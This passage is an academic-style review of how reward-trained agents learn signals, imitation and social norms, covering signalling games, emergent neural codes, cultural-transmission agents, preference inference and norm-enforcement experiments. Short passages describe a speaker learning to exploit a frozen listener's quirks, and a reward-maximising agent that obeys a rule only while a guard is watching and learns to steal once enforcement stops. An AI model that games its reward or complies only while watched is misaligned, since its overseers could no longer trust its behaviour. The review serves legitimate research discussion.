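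Barrett and Zollman went further with a rule that has almost no memory, in which players repeat whatever worked last time in the same situation and choose at random after a failure. They prove that players who follow this rule approach a perfect code with probability 1, for any number of states and however unequal their probabilities, as long as each state sometimes occurs. However, a single mistake can disrupt a perfect code and lead to more errors. Still, the proof shows that the pooling failures come from the urn rule and not from learning by reward in general.

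### Many equally good codes

However good their learning rule, players cannot learn from reward alone which perfect code other people use. Skyrms points out that if both players swap the meanings of their signals in the same way, their rewards stay the same. With n states and n signals there are n! perfect codes (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and all of them earn the same reward. In Barrett's three-state simulations, every possible assignment of signals to states turned up.

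Suppose two households have each learned a perfect code separately, and they exchange cooks. With three doors and three colours, the new cook is equally likely to have learned any of six codes. One of them agrees with the lookout's code on all three doors, three agree on exactly one door, and two agree on none. The average is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1 door out of three. With n doors and n colours, the average is still one door, because the new cook is equally likely to have learned the lookout's signal for each of the n doors. The cook therefore acts correctly with probability 1/n, the same as by guessing.

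With ten signals there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and an exchanged cook with a perfect record at home would go to the right door one time in ten. More practice at home would not help, because it would only strengthen the home code. With two doors, the exchanged cook is either always right or always wrong. Even constant errors need not come from uninformative signals, since Skyrms notes that a signal can carry full information about the state when the receiver always responds with the wrong act.

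The calculation assumes that all codes are equally likely and that the households have nothing else in common. Lewis's game is the worst case in this respect. Real signals may have natural associations that make one code more likely, and people who share them would agree more often than chance. But where a convention is arbitrary, as most words are, reward within one group establishes that group's meanings and leaves outsiders' meanings unknown. For the same reason, Bakhtin and colleagues doubted that agents starting from scratch would arrive at English. The problem also hampers agents trained only with each other when they play the board game Diplomacy with people.

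Suppose instead that one of the outsiders, a person, joins the game as the lookout and always lights red for front and blue for back. The cook's red urn can then gain only "front" balls, since no other choice succeeds with red. After eight successes it holds nine "front" balls and one "back", so the cook responds correctly to red 90 per cent of the time. Reward has led the cook to adopt a code that the person supplied, without any recording to imitate. This is learning from "reward alone" in the looser sense, which allows people to be players in the learner's world.

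### Codes that neural networks invent

Real agents use neural networks instead of urns, and they have to communicate about much more than two doors. Around 2017, several research groups reported that such agents had developed languages people could interpret when rewarded only for success at a shared task. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested how far this depended on the design of the game.

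Their world contains 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, can't see it but has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then guesses, and both agents get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

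In training, the agents learned to earn nearly all the available reward in every version of the game. But when each had 64 symbols to choose from, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and identified each object with a two-symbol code. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both stood for a filled red triangle. The agents succeeded only 25.6 per cent of the time on objects they had not met in training, which had no agreed code.

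Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols, enough for one per attribute, and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per possible value. A person would probably assign them that way. The agents instead used a single question symbol for each pair of attributes, and the answerer's second symbol could not be understood without the first. The code worked better on new objects than the catalogue numbers had, but still failed on new combinations of attributes.

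The agents developed word-like symbols only under tighter restrictions. Kottur and colleagues limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that it couldn't give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The questioner then used one symbol to ask about shape, another for colour and a third for style. Symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to the colour question. An observer with the full list of meanings could work out a likely conversation about an object the agents had never encountered.

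That observer would still need the list, because symbol 1 could just as well have meant red. There are 4! = 24 equally good ways to assign four symbols to four colours. The restrictions, which researchers chose after seeing earlier attempts fail, gave the code a structure people can recognise, but the meaning of each symbol was still arbitrary.

### Reward applied to English

Researchers can avoid an arbitrary vocabulary by starting with agents that already know some English and using reward to improve them. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* that if the speaker and the listener both keep learning, the meanings of their words are likely to move away from English, because reward depends only on whether the two understand each other. Freezing the listener, so that only the speaker learns, largely prevents this change in meaning, known as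 semantic drift. But earlier experiments found that a speaker can still learn to exploit quirks in how a frozen listener responds.

Stöpler and colleagues used a frozen listener to ask whether wanting to be understood could teach a language model grammar. The speaker summarises a passage, and the listener, which sees only the summary, answers a question about it. The speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one. Since the speaker could earn full marks by copying out the whole passage, some versions subtract a penalty for length:

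score = (1 − λ) × match − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.5 and the passage has 100 words, a grammatical 20-word summary that leads to a perfect answer scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. If the speaker shortens the summary to 12 words by dropping words such as "the" and "of", and the listener still answers perfectly, the score rises to 0.44.

The speaker's summaries did come to resemble telegrams, and it became worse at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. When Stöpler and colleagues instead penalised text to which the listener assigned low probability, the speaker's grammar stayed much the same. The listener understood less when its input was ungrammatical, so the reward did contain some information about grammar, but none of the versions improved the speaker's grammar.

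Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) came closer to a child's situation in *Wanting to be Understood*. Their "child" was a very small language model, with about 2.9 million parameters. It first learned to predict text from about 725,000 words that parents had spoken to babies up to a year old. It then held 25-turn conversations with Gemini, Google's large language model, which played the parent in about 200 play scenes, such as exploring a bin of textured objects. The reward was Gemini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how intelligible each of the child's utterances was.

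Xu and colleagues compared the child model's knowledge of language before and after this training:

| Test | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true word classes, such as noun and verb | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correct endings and compounds for invented words, such as "wugs" | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Correlation with true categories of meaning, such as animals and food | 0.26 | 0.22 |
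| Picking the odd word out of three (chance is 33.3%) | 51.02% | 52.04% |

The differences are small and vary in direction, and a test with eleven items would be unlikely to detect a modest gain. The model learned what little it did about grammar and meaning by predicting parents' speech, and reward did not consistently improve the results.

Reward did change how the model talked. Its intelligibility ratings rose during training, but this is weak evidence by itself because the ratings were also the reward. Its utterances also became more like those of real children at 20 months, which is stronger evidence because the model was not rewarded for that resemblance. Xu and colleagues suggest that interaction may matter more for using language effectively than for learning its structure.

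They also point out that being understood is rarely a child's final goal. A child who asks for water usually wants a drink. Their model had no such needs, and its only reward was the score Gemini gave it.

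## Agents that learn to follow a human demonstrator

The cook in the signalling game could learn a person's code because that person was in the game, acting on that code. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent in a similar position in a much richer world. The agent, built at Google DeepMind, has to visit coloured spheres in an order it can't see, while a companion who knows the order moves around nearby. It learned to copy the companion without being rewarded for copying, and it could also copy a path recorded from a human player.

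Unlike a program trained by imitation learning, the agent has no record of its companion's actions and only sees the companion from outside, as one more moving object. The network no longer changes during the tests, so the agent must pick up each new route by watching and hold it in memory.

### A hidden order and a companion who knows it

The world is a simulated square of bumpy land with obstacles to walk around or jump over. At the start of each round, or episode, the program scatters the spheres and picks a cyclic order at random. The agent gets +1 for the first sphere it enters and +1 for each further sphere in the right order. It loses 1 point for entering a wrong sphere and gets nothing for going back into the sphere it has just left. The agent may go round the cycle in either direction.

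With n spheres there are (n − 1)! possible cycles, and two of them are correct, so the chance of guessing a correct one is 2/(n − 1)!. That is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five.

During training, the companion is a scripted bot, and the designers give it the correct order. The bot disappears and reappears at random during each episode, which Bhoopchand and colleagues call expert dropout. An agent that only follows the bot gets no reward while the bot is gone, so memorising the route earns more reward.

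Bhoopchand and colleagues measure how much the agent gains from its companion by comparing the agent's scores when the companion is present throughout (A_full), present for only the first half (A_half), and absent (A_solo). E is the companion's own score.

transmission = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Suppose the companion scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets the route at once scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that follows and remembers the route perfectly scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the companion gets 0 on this measure, however well it plays.

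In a small, empty world with four spheres, one agent passed through all of these stages in training. Its transmission score rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell back towards 0 while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to try different orders of visiting the spheres for itself and stick with the one that gave reward. It became slightly more efficient than the bot, because the bot walked through the centre of every sphere when touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without a companion never learned to experiment like this.

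### The tests with a human player

For the human tests, a member of the research team who knew the correct order played each task alone, and the program then replayed the recorded path alongside the agent. The agent had trained only with bots. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* reports a transmission score of 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, although the best agents had never trained on four-sphere games. Scores with five spheres were lower.

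These results show that the agent could follow somebody who moved differently from a bot. But they come from recordings of one person, who walked purposefully, always knew the way and could not react to the agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that they cannot generalise from these results to a human population.

The evidence for memory is stronger. In a longer test, the companion left for good after the first 900 steps, and the agent continued for another 8,100. It kept scoring well for several more 900-step stretches, even though no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800 steps.

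A companion might also help just by drawing the agent towards the spheres. To rule this out, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a test from animal research. They showed the agent one direction round the cycle in some episodes and the reverse in others, with both directions earning the same reward. Over 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed was in the direction its companion had taken.

### What the agent needed besides reward

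Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the parts of their training method to see which ones mattered:

| Removed from training | Result |
|---|---|
| The companion | The agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether |
| Memory | It scored nothing |
| The attention task | It treated the companion as background noise and scored nothing |
| The companion's absences | It could follow, but could not carry on alone |
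| The gradual widening of the range of worlds | It did much worse in complex worlds |

The attention task, used only during training, has the agent predict where its companion is relative to itself. Errors in these predictions adjust the same network that chooses the agent's actions, with ten times the weight of the reinforcement learning term. The correct answers come from a sensor whose readings the policy never receives. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that agents trained with the task developed memory units that signalled whether the companion was present, and they found no such units in agents trained without it. They compare the task to the attention that infants pay to faces from a very young age.

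The supplement states that "environment reward alone" is sufficient for this kind of learning, given suitably varied worlds and attention biases. The need for attention biases weakens that claim a good deal. Memory is a general-purpose ability, and the varied worlds and the companion's absences only arrange the agent's experience, but the attention task is a second kind of teaching that singles out other agents as the thing to watch. Still, an agent can predict where its companion is without going there, and only reward gave it a reason to follow. It seems fair to say that the attention task taught the agent to notice its companion, and reward taught it to use what it noticed.

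### Why agents often fail to learn from others

The spheres come from a simpler game in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020). A novice shares a 13 × 13 grid with two experts and three goals that look alike. Only one direction round the goals is correct, and a wrong goal loses 1.5 points. The first goal always earns a point, but a novice that guesses the next one scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.5) = −0.25 on average, so guessing improves its total score only if it can already use what the guess reveals.

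With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, every novice learned to collect the first point and stop, even with the experts in view. Ndousse and colleagues explain this from the way the algorithm learns. After an episode, it changes the policy in proportion to

Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

The first factor is the change to the policy that would make action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ, and Rₜ is the reward that followed. Suppose a novice has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The novice watches an expert open the door but doesn't reach the goal itself. Every Rₜ is then 0, so every term in the sum is 0, and the demonstration doesn't change the policy.

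Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the novice a second task, predicting its own next view of the grid. When a door opens unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong, and the network learns from the error even without reward. This task is less specific than DeepMind's because it doesn't mark which parts of the view are other agents. With it, most novices ended up scoring higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely.

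The novices beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties for its mistakes, then following it once the right order was clear. This takes some skill at reading others but no concern for them. The expert gains nothing from being followed, and its losses don't affect the novice's reward.

Two features of the game encouraged the novices to watch. Agents turned from red to blue as they earned rewards and back to red after a mistake, so a novice could see who was doing well. Without the penalty, the novices explored for themselves and did not come to rely on the experts.

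Novices that had learned to watch others also followed new experts in two other environments, a maze and a game with four goals, where they did better than both the original experts and agents trained by imitation learning. But novices that had always trained alongside other agents stopped exploring when left alone. Ndousse and colleagues fixed this in one agent by having it train alone in three-quarters of its later episodes. It then did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

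Reward can sometimes produce following without any prediction exercise. The DeepMind supplement describes an earlier study in which agents learned to find and follow an expert through a small maze, with reward only for reaching the goal. It also argues that this is impossible if an agent can see everything that affects its reward and learns about each situation separately, because the expert's behaviour then gives it no new information. Other people are worth watching when they know something the learner can't see. Silver and colleagues speculated that reward could drive imitation, and these experiments support that idea in cases where others have useful knowledge that is hard to learn alone.

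### Following the wrong guide

When Bhoopchand and colleagues had the bot demonstrate a wrong route, the agent copied the route and kept to it after the bot left. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visits the spheres in a bad order. The agent observes its latest reward, so it had the information to notice the mistake. It kept following the bot and losing points, and finished far below an agent that moved at random.

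Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. The reward was correct, since it was given only for visiting the right spheres. But the companions in training were nearly perfect, so following them earned almost as much reward as finding the correct order, and nothing in training forced the agent to distinguish the two goals. Both groups of researchers suggest training with a wider range of companions, including bad ones.

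That would probably teach the agent whom to follow. Learning what a companion wants is a further step, which neither game required. Ndousse and colleagues point out that their novices and experts had the same reward function, so the novices had no need to infer the experts' goals. People often have different goals, so someone looking for lunch can't rely on following a stranger, who may be going to an appointment.

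It isn't clear whether the DeepMind agent remembers the order of the spheres or only a path across the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the demonstrator vanishes. They leave open whether this kind of training could lead an agent to represent people's beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

A more sophisticated observer might try to work out the companion's goal from its path. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle the question. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy π:

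p(R) = π

The observer sees only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the generous assumption that the observer already knows all of π, which means it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Suppose a guest values tea at 1, nothing at 0 and coffee at −1, and always picks the best option on offer. Given tea or coffee, the guest takes tea, and given coffee or nothing, the guest takes nothing. A second guest has the opposite tastes, with coffee at 1 and tea at −1, and is perfectly perverse, always picking the *worst* option on offer. This guest also takes tea over coffee, and nothing over coffee. No further offer will distinguish the two. In symbols, let the perverse planner −p do with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

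−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A host can predict both guests perfectly, but to please them, the host should bring tea to the first and coffee to the second.

The anti-expert bot's path is also ambiguous, since it fits a competent player who wants the bad order and a perverse player who wants the good one equally well. A planner that ignores rewards and just carries out π is compatible with any reward function, including one that is always zero, so there are many other possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whichever reward function the observer chooses, acting on it could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

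Scientists face a similar problem, since countless absurd theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner p and reward function R. Changing p and R to −p and −R adds only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long, and simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

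They also argue that a sensible account of a human, with all our biases, is more complex than some of the absurd accounts. This argument is weaker, because they offer it as a conjecture and a complicated account might still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on it.

### Where assumptions about people come from

The natural reply is that people mostly choose things they like. A host who assumes this can learn from a single choice that a guest prefers tea. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on a formal version of this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly judge what others want, and that their judgements often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive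 them from observation alone.

Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out many possible explanations of their choices but leaves hard cases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Most of us would call that a bias, but would call paying more for better chocolate a preference. An observer needs a way to tell biases from preferences, and people disagree about which is which, both between cultures and within them.

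An observer can also mistake what a person wants by misjudging what she believes, even when she is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She might want his money and think the odds favor her, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then acts on what she wants.

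An agent would not learn such assumptions by earning a point whenever a guest says thank you, because saying thank you is also behaviour. The perverse guest does whatever the ordinary guest does, and so also thanks the host for tea. The agent would learn to bring tea to both, and its reward would not depend on which of them enjoyed it.

The agent could also assume that other people want what it wants. This worked in the sphere games because everyone had the same reward function, and it probably works fairly well between people, who share many needs. For an artificial agent, it leads to the mistake Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described, in which a robot watches someone drink coffee and tries to get coffee for itself. Alternatively, a designer can build in assumptions about people, or the agent can learn the assumptions people already hold, for example from what they write about one another.

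## Agents that learn to obey and enforce rules

In the sphere games, everyone had the same reward function, and the companion lost nothing by being followed. Many human norms deal with harder cases, where one person can gain at another's expense. For example, they settle who may take what or who has to do the dull work. To find out whether such norms arise among agents that each maximise their own reward, researchers put several of these agents into small worlds where their interests conflict.

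### Apples and wolves

The simplest conflict of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

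People rarely decide whether to cooperate by choosing between two buttons. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperating usually means behaving in a certain way over a long time, and that a learner has to find out how to cooperate while also finding out whether cooperating is worthwhile. They call a Markov game with this kind of conflict between individual and collective interests a sequential social dilemma, and they built two.

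In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and each apple grows back after a set time. Both agents can fire a beam. Firing earns no reward in itself, but an agent that takes two hits disappears for a while and leaves all the apples to its rival. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often where apples were scarce or where hits removed the rival for a long time, and rarely where apples were plentiful.

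In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the extra reward for a joint capture was larger or that distance was greater. Some met up before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helped the agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating a hunt in Wolfpack.

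In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. In Gathering, this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds the opposite in a mathematical analysis, where reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future enough. The effect of valuing the future seems to depend on whether the later reward comes from a partner's cooperation or from a rival's removal.

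The agents in Gathering were peaceful because they had no reason to attack while there were plenty of apples, not because they had learned a norm against attacking. When Leibo and colleagues made apples scarce, the agents they trained became aggressive.

### Cooperation through mutual pressure

Agents can also learn to cooperate when defecting is tempting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed habits, such as usually cooperating after the other player has cooperated. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work out the other player's strategy from its moves and adapt during the game.

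An agent that adapts can be extorted. Another learner can choose its moves so that the adaptable agent does best by cooperating, even on unequal terms. Weis and colleagues trained agents to extort others this way, and when they paired two of them, each made the other more cooperative. Agents trained against the full mixture of opponents also learned to cooperate, but those that met only other learners, or knew from the start whom they faced, learned to defect.

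This is good evidence for part of the reward-alone proposal. The agents had no social drive, but they learned to predict other players and cooperate with them because doing so increased their reward. However, the researchers had to supply a varied set of opponents. Since each agent cooperated under pressure from the other, their cooperation isn't evidence that either cared how the other did.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has the same aim in sequential social dilemmas. Its agent learns only from its own reward and models its opponent.

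### A useful taboo and a pointless one

A norm usually involves third parties who punish an offence even when it did not harm them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to punish in this way and to avoid punishment.

Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, look for berries in a small two-dimensional world. The berries come in many colours, are worth 4 points each, and are so abundant that the agents don't need to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point.

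The agents can also fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35. In some versions of the game, certain berries are taboo. Eating one marks an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Any agent that hits a marked agent gets a bonus of 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The offender still loses 35 points, so each such punishment lowers the group's total by 20.

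Köster and colleagues compared three versions:

| Version | Taboo berries | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | They never learned to avoid the poisonous berry |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | They learned to avoid it, and eventually earned more in total than agents without rules |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | They learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster, and earned the most in the middle of training |

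Without a taboo, an agent that eats a poisonous berry has usually eaten many others by the time the poison takes effect, so it can't tell which berry was responsible. If the berry is taboo, punishment for eating it comes sooner than the poison's effects and is easier to connect with the berry.

The benefit of the pointless taboo is more surprising, because it makes the agents spend points on punishing something harmless. Köster and colleagues explain it by the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so a second taboo gives the agents more practice. Once punishment is quick and reliable, each agent can more easily learn what to avoid. Late in training, agents with two taboos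 ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though twice as many were available.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 separate populations under each set of rules and divided the training into ten periods. The silly rule produced significantly higher total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the difference in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker with two (−0.39), where it could have been due to chance.

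The agents followed a useful rule without understanding its purpose. They learned both taboos only as colours that led to a loss of 35 points. They would presumably have learned to avoid any other harmless berry just as readily.

The agents also had a lot of help. The game decided which berries were taboo and marked offenders, and Köster and colleagues stress that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing. They do not claim to have shown that punishment would arise on its own. Children may learn in a different order from the agents, since *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that children's early enforcement of norms builds on early compliance.

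### Where the content of a norm comes from

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents determine what was forbidden. Each agent sees every punishment in the group and trains a separate network to predict which behaviour the group will punish. The agent gets a small extra reward for punishing what the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else. These incentives give it a social drive but don't specify any particular norm.

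In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group concentrates on one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. When agents had a drive to punish the same behaviour as the rest of the group, populations were more likely to settle on a single colour, and they earned more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. But some populations settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the habit reinforces itself.

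These groups of agents developed their own norms, and which norms they developed depended on chance. A newcomer would therefore have to learn the local rule from the group.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newcomers learn a group's rules. The newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café with a task to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents follow a hidden rule, such as which door to use or what shape the queue should take, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary so that no newcomer can know them in advance.

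Li and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent from scratch on each rule for a million steps. Agents with one type of network completed the task without breaking the rule in 8.0 per cent of tests, and agents with the other type did so in 12.7 per cent. In a layout they had not seen before, both types did so in 2.0 per cent of tests. The task was easy, and one type completed it every time when there were no penalties for violations and collisions. With the penalties, that type achieved only 10.7 per cent of its goals.

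Language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge about people, did better after only 200 steps in the café. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. Across half of the rules, the best human result for each averaged 88.0 per cent.

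The models learned mostly from their own punishments. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed rule 173 times without being punished, and gave up the belief only after it was penalised for one of its own moves. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues also used reward to train a small language model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on new rules rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

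An agent can learn norms without punishment if its designer builds in the assumption that there are rules to find. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) infer a group's rules by observing its experienced members, and then comply with those rules. The study leaves open what would motivate an agent to comply.

### Adding other people to the reward

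A designer can supply such a motive by making each agent's reward depend on how the others are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics, in which people dislike having less than others and also, usually to a lesser degree, having more:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

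N is the number of agents, rᵢ is agent i's ordinary reward, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalizes it for earning more, as a simple model of guilt. Since the agents earn their rewards at different times, the version for Markov games compares running totals that give older rewards less weight.

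Suppose four agents have 5 apples each and a fifth has taken 10. For one of the four, with α = 5 and no guilt term, U is 5 − (5/4) × 5 = −1.25. If that agent fines the fifth 50 points, it loses 1 point itself. It is then 1 point behind the other three and ahead of the fifth, so its U rises to 4 − (5/4) × 3 = 0.25. An agent that maximised only its ordinary reward would have no immediate reason to give up that point.

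Hughes and colleagues tried the formula in two games with five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents with ordinary rewards failed in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned up, and the group earned much more. In Harvest, one envious agent was enough to stop the others from overharvesting, although the group lost a great deal in fines.

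The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the social part of the reward. Agents with the guilt term were also easy to exploit, so cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have it.

Another test addressed more directly whether agents cared about others. One agent had all the apples and could press a button to send any uneaten ones to an agent in a separate room. Agents with ordinary rewards had no reason to press it. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even though they lost apples and nobody could punish them for keeping everything. In a related game, envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples without getting any themselves. The same formula produced generosity or spite depending on which weight the designer made large.

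Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a drive that doesn't refer to anyone's welfare. They rewarded agents for influencing others:

reward = a × e + b × c

Here e is the ordinary reward, and a and b are weights. The influence term c measures how much the agent's action changes the probabilities of other agents' actions, compared with the average over the actions it could have taken. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples they couldn't see. Groups with the influence reward earned more reward in both Cleanup and Harvest than the inequity-averse agents had, without needing to see each other's rewards. But a threat can change somebody's behaviour as much as a helpful signal can, and Jaques and colleagues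 acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness in a social reward. Agents outside a simulation can rarely see each other's rewards, so in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent estimates how well another is doing by applying its own reward model to the other's situation. The estimate matches the other's reward only when both agents want the same things.

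### When breaking a rule pays

An agent without a social drive obeys a rule only if breaking it costs more than it gains. Suppose a tree is off limits, taking an apple from it gains 1, and getting caught costs 5. If the chance of getting caught is p, the average result of taking the apple is

1 − 5p

If breaking a rule gains an agent 1 point and getting caught carries a penalty of 5, a pure reward-maximiser obeys only while the chance of getting caught exceeds 0.2. More generally, the threshold is the gain divided by the penalty. With a fine of 50, as in the games Hughes and colleagues used, it would be 0.02.

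In the berry game, an agent gains 4 points for eating a harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if it is punished, so obeying the taboo is the better choice when the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The real threshold is lower because permitted berries are plentiful, and an agent that obeys loses little more than the time it takes to reach the next one.

Suppose a guard watches the tree half the time and catches every thief. If the agent can't tell when the guard is there, its chance of being caught stealing, p, is 0.5, and it always obeys. If it learns the guard's timetable, it obeys only when the guard is present, so predicting people better makes it less compliant.

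*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone follows a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. Someone who thought it wrong to take the apples would leave them alone at any value of p, whereas the reward-maximiser's behaviour changes completely at p = 0.2.

An agent trained in a population that punishes certain acts will avoid those acts, whether they are theft, planting the wrong colour or talking to an unpopular neighbour. It makes the same calculation in each case. Its compliance depends on the sanctions, so the population determines which norms it follows.

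### When the sanctions stop

One reply is that trained agents don't redo this calculation every time. They have learned habits, which may persist after the punishment stops. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation.

Köster and colleagues have some evidence that agents keep obeying a rule when nobody can punish them. They took agents from different stages of training and put each one alone in an empty room with a single berry for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with taboos tended to avoid the forbidden berries, including one that was harmless. However, the researchers had switched off learning for these tests, so the agents could not have discovered that the rule no longer applied.

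An agent that keeps learning may quickly discover that a rule is no longer enforced. Suppose the chance of getting caught at the apple tree has been 0.5, so the agent values taking an apple at 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and leaving it at 0. Then the guard retires. If each correction closes half the gap, one unpunished theft raises the estimate to −0.25 and a second raises it to 0.375, so the agent now prefers to steal. The agent has to take apples to learn this. If it tries a forbidden apple at random once in every 100 visits, it will need about 200 visits on average to unlearn the rule.

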